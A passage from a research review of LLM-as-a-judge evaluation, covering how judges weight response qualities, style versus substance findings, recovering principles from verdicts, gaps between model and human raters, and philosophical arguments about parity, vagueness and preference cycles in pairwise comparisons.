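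Agreement was also lowest on the qualities that matter most. When any two of the 21 judges picked different winners, they agreed on only 66.0% of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Selection explains some of this, because judges that pick different winners will tend to differ on any quality that strongly affects the verdict. Across all pairs, the figures for correctness and factual accuracy were 88.1% and 83.0%. Still, when judges picked different winners and both had a firm view on correctness, they named different responses as the more correct one about a third of the time. At least one judge was mistaken in each of those cases, so calling the disagreement a difference in standards would be misleading.

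In a stricter test, the researchers included only cases where two judges shared at least 20 usable quality comparisons and agreed on every one. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one comparison conflicted. When the researchers required 40 shared comparisons, the figure fell to 7.5%, although this also changed which pairs were in the sample. The remaining disagreement could come from different priorities, noise in the single overall verdict, qualities missing from the list, or the size of the differences, since the method records only their direction.

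### From verdicts to weights

To estimate a judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted the graded weighted model, σ(b + w·d), with 87 qualities in d. A quality counts as 0 if the judge gave no stable answer about it. The judge's own overall verdict is y, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−y(b + w·d))) + λ‖w‖²,

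where the sum runs over all the pairs. The first part is small when the model gives a high probability to the verdicts that the judge actually gave. The second part penalises large weights, so that a quality that rarely differs between responses doesn't get an extreme weight by accident. The fitted model correctly predicted about 82% of a judge's verdicts on pairs left out of the fitting.

Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data. The two sets of weights correlated at 0.837 to 0.973, depending on the judge. A standard correction for the extra noise in half the data, 2r/(1 + r), raised the range to 0.911–0.986. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had identical true weights, estimation noise lowered the correlation only to about 0.94. The judges' priorities therefore overlap a good deal,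 but noise alone does not explain their differences.

Differences in perception could have affected these weights, so the researchers refitted every judge's weights using the same quality comparisons, taken from the majority view of the 19 judges. The correlation between judges fell slightly, to 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. All 19 judges gave positive weight to correctness and to the quality of a response's strategy, but their weights otherwise varied. Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

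Another check makes perception look more important. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, prediction accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they kept the weights and replaced the quality comparisons instead, it fell to 73.9%. They caution that the two replacements aren't equally large changes, so the drops don't measure how much each source contributes to disagreement. But the result doesn't support the idea that judges differ mainly in their priorities.

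The halves came from the same collection, so the high reliability shows that a judge's average priorities are stable, but not that the judge applies the same priorities to every kind of request. A judge might favor brevity in a coding answer and warmth in a letter of condolence, and one set of weights would blend the two. On Chang's account, varying the priorities this way would be proper, because the covering value depends on the situation. "The judge's standard" would then be an average of several standards.

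The weights describe only the judge's behaviour. A judge might form an overall impression without comparing separate qualities, and information inside a model may not affect its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same models' internal activity matched them 84.6% of the time.

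### Giving a judge different priorities

If a judge's weighting of qualities is separate from its assessment of them, a developer should be able to change the weighting without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge's quality comparisons and fitting new weights to the labels that came with each dataset. They used 75% of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, inflated the gain because its pairs differed so sharply in style that the labels were easy to predict. Without it, the gain was 3.99 points.

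Some of the improvement may come from lower noise rather than from different priorities, since a reweighted verdict combines 174 calls per pair, while the original verdict came from one call in one order. The labels also came from people, AI models and benchmark designers, and they reward different things. Choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another, so no single set of weights could suit both.

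The researchers also compared reweighting with the more familiar method of writing criteria into the prompt. For each of four judges and each dataset, they took the six qualities with the largest fitted weights, then either named them in the prompt or combined the judge's comparisons on them using fitted weights.

| Judge | Original prompt | Six criteria named in the prompt | Six fitted weights |
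|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Naming the criteria helped all four judges, and weighting them helped three of the four more than naming did. The comparison somewhat favours weighting, because the weights are based on thousands of labels that show how much each quality should count, while the prompt only names the six criteria. A list of criteria leaves the judge to decide what to do when they conflict. When the researchers named the criteria for Qwen3.5-4B, its agreement with the labels rose, but its fitted weights moved further from the target weights.

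However, a weighted sum doesn't capture everything. Reweighting beat fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, on all four judges when each dataset had 256 labels, but fine-tuning did better on three of them when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that a judge may weigh qualities differently from one request to another, which a single set of weights can't express.

### Does style outweigh substance?

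Feuer and colleagues made an earlier and better-known argument for implicit standards. They changed the prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark so that the judge compared each pair of responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as giving an overall preference. They then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

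| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They concluded that judges given several criteria and no weights quietly reweight them in favour of style and completeness.

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are correlated with each other. This weakens the inference because a model that writes well often knows more too, so its scores for style and correctness rise together and either could explain the overall score. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so the correlation between safety and overall scores is little evidence of how much weight the judge gives safety.

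The figure for style is also too high for two separate judgements, which would hardly ever match that closely even if one strongly influenced the other. The judge gave all its answers in response to one prompt, and "style" is a vague word, so the style score may have just repeated the overall preference. We can't tell from the correlation whether style determined the overall verdict or the reverse. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by asking about each quality in a separate call.

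In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on correlations, Feuer and colleagues altered all of the top-scoring model's responses in one respect and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each response, 8% when they made the responses bland and repetitive, 63% when they compressed them, and 96% when they rewrote them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone.

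These numbers show that the judge tolerated errors that many users would care about. They are weaker evidence of how it weighs accuracy against tone, because the alterations weren't the same size. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the factual error affected one claim. The judge may also have docked only 13% because it missed errors, rather than because it noticed them and gave them too little weight. No human raters scored the same altered responses, so we can't say how much the judge's reaction to sarcasm differed from a person's.

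The closest recent counterpart is *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made minimal changes to the substance of texts and, separately, changes to register alone. Human annotators confirmed the direction of each change in substance. Seven judges scored 0.945 for stability when only the register changed, but 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. For example, they usually noticed when a claim had come to cover more cases but largely missed when it had become more strongly worded. This suggests that much of the problem is that judges don't notice changes in substance. The high stability score doesn't show that style has lost its influence, because the researchers set the judges' decision thresholds to keep stability at 0.90 or above.

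JudgeProfile's weights for newer judges look quite different from the 2024 ranking. On a scale where the average quality has an importance of 1, final-answer correctness scored 3.9, formality 0.7 and formatting 0.4. But the list contains many overlapping qualities of presentation, such as clarity, readability, fluency and organisation, so the weight on style is spread over many entries. Judges also gave a stable comparison of correctness on only about 35% of pairs, so other qualities can decide most cases even when correctness has a large weight.

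### Recovering principles from verdicts

JudgeProfile can only assign weights to qualities that its designers thought to include. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method that generates its own candidates. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to label responses. The inverse method starts from the labels and looks for a short list c that would let a model M reproduce them:

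maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Here p_o stands for the original verdicts and p_M(c) for the verdicts that M gives when it has the list. The original verdicts can come from people or from a judge. The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and its verdict and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for many pairs.
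2. A program converts the principles into vectors and groups similar ones together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random, which removes near-duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and says whether it favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant. The program compares these votes with the original verdicts.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the verdicts or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

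Findeis and colleagues then gave the finished list to a model and counted how many verdicts it reproduced, using unseen pairs where they had enough data. High agreement can be misleading, because the model may have reached the same verdicts without the list. On AlpacaEval's human labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a list as with an ordinary judge prompt. So the researchers reversed every label and ran the method again. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the labels with the ordinary prompt and 66% with the list, which showed that the list was having an effect. High agreement is likely to be even more misleading when a model is used to explain its own verdicts, since it could reproduce most of them from an empty list.

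A list of principles that predicts a judge's verdicts well may still not be the standard the judge applies. Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs the more detailed response also has more examples. "Prefer more detail" and "prefer more examples" then give the same verdict on those 95 pairs, so their accuracy can differ by at most five points, and a judge that applies only one of them would be hard to distinguish from a judge that applies only the other. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a principle may correlate with verdicts without having helped produce them.

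*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports two lists of principles derived from PRISM, a set of conversations rated by people from many countries. The list derived by DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced 65.7% of the unseen labels, and the one derived by GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's list emphasised understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice, including on cash flow. Predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either list as the account of what the raters wanted.

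Clifford and colleagues also showed that a list of principles doesn't determine the verdicts. They compared a language model that read the whole list with a majority vote of the principles, and the two chose the same response only 73.4% of the time. After they rewrote vague principles and removed weak ones, agreement rose to 78.4%. The list doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, so the model reading it has to decide, just as a judge does when its criteria have no weights.

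Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, while one model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5% of the time. A model therefore disagreed with itself about 70% as often as two models disagreed with each other. The 72.2% is well below the agreement that Cao and colleagues found on stable comparisons, but close to the 76.5% they found when each judge judged a pair once.

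### Where models and people part ways

In *Feedback Forensics*, some of the same researchers (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to measure which traits judges reward. They analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo each judged about 10,000 pairs of responses. A separate model marked which response in each pair showed more of a trait. Their "strength" measure is Cohen's kappa between those marks and the verdicts, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait.

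| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

These results count against the idea that a model judge applies a standard unlike people's. All five sets of verdicts show a preference for the same traits, and the preference is strongest in GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler rules than people do. Greater consistency could also explain much of the difference. If a fifth of a rater's votes were coin tosses, the measured strength of each preference would shrink by a fifth, and the experts' figures for verbosity and formatting are about 0.8 times GPT-4-Turbo's. The ratio for formal language is nearer 0.6, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference there.

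*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models the gap directly. It treats a judge's underlying score for a response as the human score, rescaled, plus a weighted sum of measurable features:

judge score = β × human score + γ·x.

If an entry in γ is zero, the judge and people treat that feature alike. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* compared six judges with people on two datasets and found systematic gaps. The paper notes that a gap isn't necessarily the judge's fault, since people have biases too. It also warns that removing a judge's preference for a feature people also value could move its verdicts further from theirs.

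Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for differences without a prepared list of traits. For each of 27,734 pairs, they converted the two responses into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that expresses each difference as a combination of a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature from its clearest examples, and another model checked the descriptions against new pairs; 18 features passed this check. The researchers estimated how much each of these changed a response's chance of winning, with the other features held constant.

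GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on roughly 70% of these pairs. All three preferred responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. People were also more willing than GPT-5.1 and Claude to reward a response that complied with a harmful request. These differences explain only part of the judges' behaviour. The readable features predicted verdicts modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Features from a network trained on the verdicts scored above 0.8, so much of what drives the verdicts is regular enough to learn, but hardly any of these features had a description that held up.

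On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users about 30% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues report that it preferred longer, more formal academic answers and more cautious legal ones. But agreement well below chance suggests that Reddit's votes also reflect something other than the quality of advice. For instance, users gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured those replies.

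The widest gap between model judges and people comes from fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a model that reasons before it writes. Five judge setups, using different models or prompts, preferred that story in 87% to 99% of the comparisons in which they chose a winner, but only 58% of human votes favoured it. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and this link was weaker in the human ratings. The same kind of judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so testing it on those would not have warned a developer of the problem. The judges also agreed with each other far more than with people, which suggests that many models share part of the unstated standard. The human readers differed among themselves from story to story and from one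 aspect of depth to another.

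## The case that many pairs have no better response

A judge can have stable priorities and still have no grounds for naming a winner. For the egg pair, neither the prompt nor the user's question indicates whether detail or brevity matters more, so a judge that picks either response has assumed which one does. On the third view of what judges do, that judge hasn't found the better response, because there isn't one until someone supplies the missing priority.

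Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge gives a strict verdict that depends on an extra premise it doesn't state. The term describes only the judge's output, not what happens inside the model. A judge that writes "the user is probably a beginner, so detail matters more" has also added a premise, but a reader can see it and object.

### Why a pair might lack a winner

There are at least four possible reasons:

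- **Equality.** The responses are equally good, perhaps because they differ only by a synonym. A tie is the right verdict, and a coin toss would do no harm.
- **An unspecified covering value.** Nobody has settled the respect in which one response should be better. A winner may appear once someone does.
- **Vagueness.** The respect is settled, but "better" in that respect has blurred edges, as "tall" does, and the pair falls in the blurred region.
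- **Parity.** The respect is settled and the responses are comparable, yet neither is better and they are not equally good.

Alternatively, one response may be better but nobody can tell which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls philosophers who explain hard comparisons this way "epistemicists". An epistemicist would say the judge's verdict on the egg pair is a guess about which response is in fact better.

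The egg pair has no better response mainly because it lacks a covering value. If the user adds "I'm standing at the stove", the short response is better. Other pairs may have no better response even after the user has explained everything, and vagueness and parity matter for those pairs.

One response can be better than another even without a common unit for comparing them. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, though we have no unit of well-being that would let us call it 6.4 times better. Likewise, a judge can prefer a safe recipe to a dangerous one without assigning numerical weights.

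### The small-improvement argument

Most people assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Lengths work like this. Chang calls the assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and argues that values don't always fit it. Her case begins with an argument that other philosophers had used before her. With the covering value held fixed:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
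2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. Chang's example is a choice between a legal career and a philosophical one, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two had been equally good, the extra money would have made the legal career the better one.

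An epistemicist can reply that we are unsure how the careers compare. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is less plausible: whether a cup of coffee or a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to you. You might judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. You are unlikely to be missing a fact about your own taste. This answer is weaker for a judge's verdicts, because whether advice about eggs is helpful depends on its readers, and a judge has no special authority over what helps them.

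Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that an epistemicist, who thinks the conclusion is wrong, must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

So far, the argument shows only that "better", "worse" and "equally good" all fail, so the two things might be incomparable. To rule that out, Chang supposes that none of these relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo and ending with a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair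 incomparable, Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Some fourth relation must then hold between Mozart and Michelangelo, and Chang calls it parity.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, a long series of small steps that each seem to preserve comparability doesn't show that the final pair is comparable.

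### The vagueness reply

John Broome gives the main rival account in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). A vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and one thing is definitely better than another only if it is better on every sharpening. Broome's example is a student of Sartre's who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Staying is definitely better if the journey is almost certain to fail, and leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and his contribution would be great. Broome argues that the cases in between are borderline cases of "better", so there is no need for a fourth relation.

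In the egg example, we can treat each set of weights as a sharpening. If correctness has a weight of 0.5, detail has a weight between 0.2 and 0.3, and brevity gets the rest, the short response's total ranges from −0.1 to +0.1. If repairing an awkward sentence in the short response adds 0.05 to its total on every weighting, the range becomes −0.05 to +0.15. The repaired version beats the original on every weighting, but it beats the detailed response on only some. A vague "better" therefore produces the same pattern as Chang's careers. If the original responses had been tied on every weighting, the extra 0.05 would have made the repaired version better than the detailed response.

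However, the repair does raise the share of permitted weights that favour the short response, from a half to three quarters if we spread the weights evenly. Broome thinks this gradual change counts in favour of vagueness. As an option improves, its standing against its rival should improve too, which is harder to explain if neither is better across a whole band of cases. He calls this evidence inconclusive.

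Broome once made a more ambitious argument that relied on a "collapsing principle": if A is definitely not better than B, but B is not definitely not better than A, then B is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't care about size otherwise. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which would make France definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which would make France definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness account without the principle.

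Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she replies that hard comparisons leave a question open even after we stipulate an answer. Once we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, there is little left to discuss. But if a developer stipulates that detail has a weight of 0.3, the egg pair gets a winner and a user can still sensibly ask whether the detailed response is better. A developer who only wants consistent labels may be satisfied with the stipulated weight.

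### Why verdicts alone can't identify parity

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that choices alone can't clearly distinguish these hard cases from equality or uncertainty. Neither can entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. A judge that gives each response a probability of 0.5 may be comparing two equally good responses or two that are on a par, or it may be uncertain which is better.

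Slightly improving one of the responses gives a little more evidence. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A, and a judge picks A+ over A in 95% of calls but picks A over B, and A+ over B, only half the time. If the judge gave each response a single score and added independent noise of a fixed size, A and B would have the same score, and A+ would beat B 95% of the time too. The 50% result would rule out equality of that simple kind. It wouldn't establish parity, because A and A+ share nearly all their text, so the judge's errors about them would mostly cancel out, unlike its errors about two very different responses. A judge with a real but faint preference could therefore produce the same numbers, and so could a judge whose standard is vague.

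A developer may not need to settle the question. Wang draws on an account by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible orderings to jurors. Broome's account has the same arithmetic, with "sharpenings" in place of jurors. Wang suggests building AI agents with several reward models that weigh objectives slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. Wang doesn't test this proposal.

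### Which winners do the instructions support?

Pan and colleagues apply the same unanimity requirement to judge prompts. A prompt supports a winner only if that response comes out ahead under every weighting the prompt permits. The egg pair's range of −0.1 to +0.1 spans zero, so neither response qualifies. Narrowing the permitted weights can produce a winner where there was none, but it cannot reverse a verdict that the wider set supported. If the instructions say only that every criterion counts for something, a response wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, which economists call strict Pareto dominance.

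Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. It uses simple questions that a program can mark, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. The program checks each response for correctness, completeness, format, length and a required word. In one pair, both responses are correct, but only the first includes all the required working and only the second keeps to nine words.

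In the main test, six open-weight judges, running without reasoning, saw no response text, only a list showing which response was ahead on each criterion. The prompt stated the full dominance rule, banned weights, priorities and majority voting, and gave separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined". All six judges were right on all 2,855 pairs where one response dominated or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, the judges still named a winner, at rates from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

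Some of this was position bias. When Pan and colleagues swapped the labels, GLM-4-9B picked the same slot both times on 766 conflicts and the same response both times on only 176, so its 81% is mostly not evidence that it valued one criterion over another. Across all the judges, the same response won in both orders 577 times, and each time it was the one ahead on more criteria. Those verdicts matched the majority rule that the prompt had banned. When the criteria split evenly, no judge consistently favoured either response.

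Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. But better reasoning can't supply a priority the prompt leaves out. Pan and colleagues showed this by giving OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders.

| Instructions about trade-offs | Winner named on conflicts | Winner named with no stated premise | Correct on other pairs |
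|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance rule stated | 0 of 400 | none | 400 of 400 |
| No rule stated | 176 of 400 | 119 | 400 of 400 |

In all 176 cases, the judge named a winner even though it had listed criteria favoring each response. In 119 of them, its output gave no reason why one side should outweigh the other. This is the clearest evidence that a strong judge supplies missing priorities without indicating that it has done so. The evidence is limited because the output format changed along with the instructions, and because the researchers deliberately chose pairs with conflicts, so the figures don't show how common such pairs are in practice.

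GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise more often when judging ordinary responses. Pan and colleagues gave it 73 pairs from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Without a trade-off rule, it reported a conflict but still named a winner 36 times, and it stated its premise in 29 of those cases. A developer who collects only the final letter would lose that explanation.

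Strong models sometimes decide by the top criterion instead of going with a majority of the criteria. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some cases the ranking didn't determine the answer, because neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item. All four models then almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom described this as an assumption. If one response is better on the most important quality but worse on several others, a judge that decides by the top criterion would pick a different winner from a judge that counts criteria.

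Offering an answer such as "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some of Hosseini and colleagues' tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that answer on some questions that had a definite answer. A tie option can therefore make a judge miss real differences between responses, even if it also prevents the judge from inventing them.

### Whose scores go into the sum?

The unanimity rule takes a set of criterion scores as given, but people may not agree on the scores. In MultiPref, each of four raters compares the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gives an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each rater's own scores, then to the average of the other three raters' scores, and compared the results with the rater's overall verdict. In the 2,707 cases where the rule produced a winner both times and the rater had also chosen one,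 the rule contradicted the rater's verdict 0.6% of the time using the rater's own scores and 28.8% of the time using the other raters' scores. The gap was similar when they used one other rater's scores instead of the average.

JudgeProfile's roughly 86% agreement on single qualities, which seems to conflict with this, covers only order-stable comparisons, and most of the qualities were narrower than helpfulness. A MultiPref rater who has chosen a favourite may well score it as more helpful, which would explain why the 0.6% is so low. Using another person's helpfulness score would then partly mean using that person's overall verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that when two people both picked a winner, they picked different ones about 19% of the time, so some of the 28.8% is probably ordinary disagreement about the winner.

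The same problem affects judges that follow the rule perfectly. Pan and colleagues took 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and told GPT-6.1-sol to name a winner only if one response dominated. It named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. In all 16, its own assessment of the criteria showed no conflict, so the verdict followed the rule, but the human scores did not support it.

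The best figures on how many real pairs lack a supported winner come from HUMAINE, a collection in which people compare models on four criteria, including task performance and communication style, and also name an overall winner or a tie. One side dominated in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then allowed any weighting that gave each criterion between 0.2 and 0.4 of the total, which settled only another 2.5%. When the person had named an overall winner in these additional comparisons, the rule picked the other side 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one side dominated. About a fifth of all comparisons still had no supported winner, including those where all four criteria were level.

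In the comparisons that dominance didn't settle, people still named an overall winner about two thirds of the time. They may have had priorities that nobody asked about, or noticed something that the four criteria omit. So even when neither response wins on the listed criteria, one can be better for a particular person.

Those personal priorities are only moderately predictable. For 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier conflicts per rater to narrow the permitted weights. This allowed 106 more decisions on later pairs where the rater had picked a winner, but 16 (15%) were wrong. For two raters, no set of weights could reproduce even the few earlier choices, another sign that a weighted sum may be too simple.

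### When preferences go round in a circle

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Without position bias or noise, this can't happen if each response's scores on the criteria are fixed and the judge always weights the criteria the same way, because each response then has one total and the totals can be ranked. Such cycles might therefore seem to show that some pairs have no settled winner.

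*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how often cycles occur when a judge compares three models' responses to the same instruction. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models were clearly unequal and 8.45% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% however close the models were. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results for three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that, so its cycles are weak evidence about its values.

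GPT-4-Turbo's pattern is harder to interpret. Noise reverses close comparisons more easily than clear ones, so it would cause more cycles among similar models. Missing priorities would have the same effect if, when the models are similar, each response is more often better in a different way. The paper finds that position bias contributes to the cycles but doesn't fully explain them.

The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over all instructions to compare whole models, but the rankings still depended on which model they used as the fixed opponent. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting one strength score to each raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Fitting a single score to each model treats cycles as deviations from a single order.

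They could instead come from a mixture of several orders. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Detail | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Each row is consistent, but A beats B on two of the three qualities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A judge that picks the response that wins on more qualities will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that attends to a different quality on each call will produce the same cycle when its verdicts are averaged. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century.

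In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether language models behave like such a mixture. They asked seven open-weight models which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each question had its own set of 50 items, and they varied the wording, order and labels.

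If a model has a single ranking with independent noise, and it picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, it should pick i over k at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that models fell short of this standard by more than a single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

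They then fitted a mixture in which the probability of choosing i over j is

p(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

In this model, the chooser uses order k with probability πₖ. It then picks at random with probability αₖ, and otherwise compares the two items' scores θ under that order. On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single order did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes, the closest of the four to a judge's usual work.

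Finding several orders shouldn't be taken as evidence that no answer is better, because the half-life comparisons also produced several orders, and every half-life comparison has a correct answer. The same problem appears in the city comparisons, where DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orders and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the competing values they see in the moral dilemmas. They distinguish the two by the content of the orders, since the fitted mixture alone doesn't separate ignorance from a conflict of values. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orders, and that nobody has independently validated the ones they found.

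A lack of cycles doesn't show that a question has one right answer either. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas fit a single order, which protected children and pregnant women. In the human data, a similar order accounted for 59% of the mixture, and another that protected high-status people, such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. A judge like Gemma would give consistent verdicts on cases where people disagree.

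### What a forced choice can recover

The strongest practical reason to keep asking for a winner is that a direct comparison can recover differences that tied scores hide. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. When the responses were scored separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared both responses together, it called a tie on only 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties. On 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response. GPT-5 named a winner on 97.9% of these, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Random guessing would have given an accuracy near 50%. A developer who discarded every pair with tied scores would therefore lose much useful information.

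But this test can't show that every pair has a winner. It measures accuracy only on pairs where the reference labels favour one response, and those labels give each response a single number, which can't show that one response is better for a cook at the stove and the other for someone learning to cook. GPT-5 was also less accurate when the reference scores were close (66.3%) than when they were far apart (94.1%), yet it almost never called a tie. Its choice of a winner was therefore poor evidence that the pair had a clear one.

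## Preferences for length and for a model's own writing: errors or part of the standard

Suppose a judge picks the longer egg response every time. Researchers would usually call this verbosity bias, but it is a bias only if it departs from the standard for a better response. The judge is applying the standard if detail counts in a response's favor under that standard and the longer response has more of it, but is making an error if the extra words add nothing that counts.

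The three views of judging therefore disagree about what counts as a bias. If the judge is meant to stand in for human raters, a bias is anything that makes its verdicts differ from theirs. If it applies its own standard, a preference for length may be part of that standard. If nothing settles how much detail matters, there is no correct verdict against which to measure a bias.

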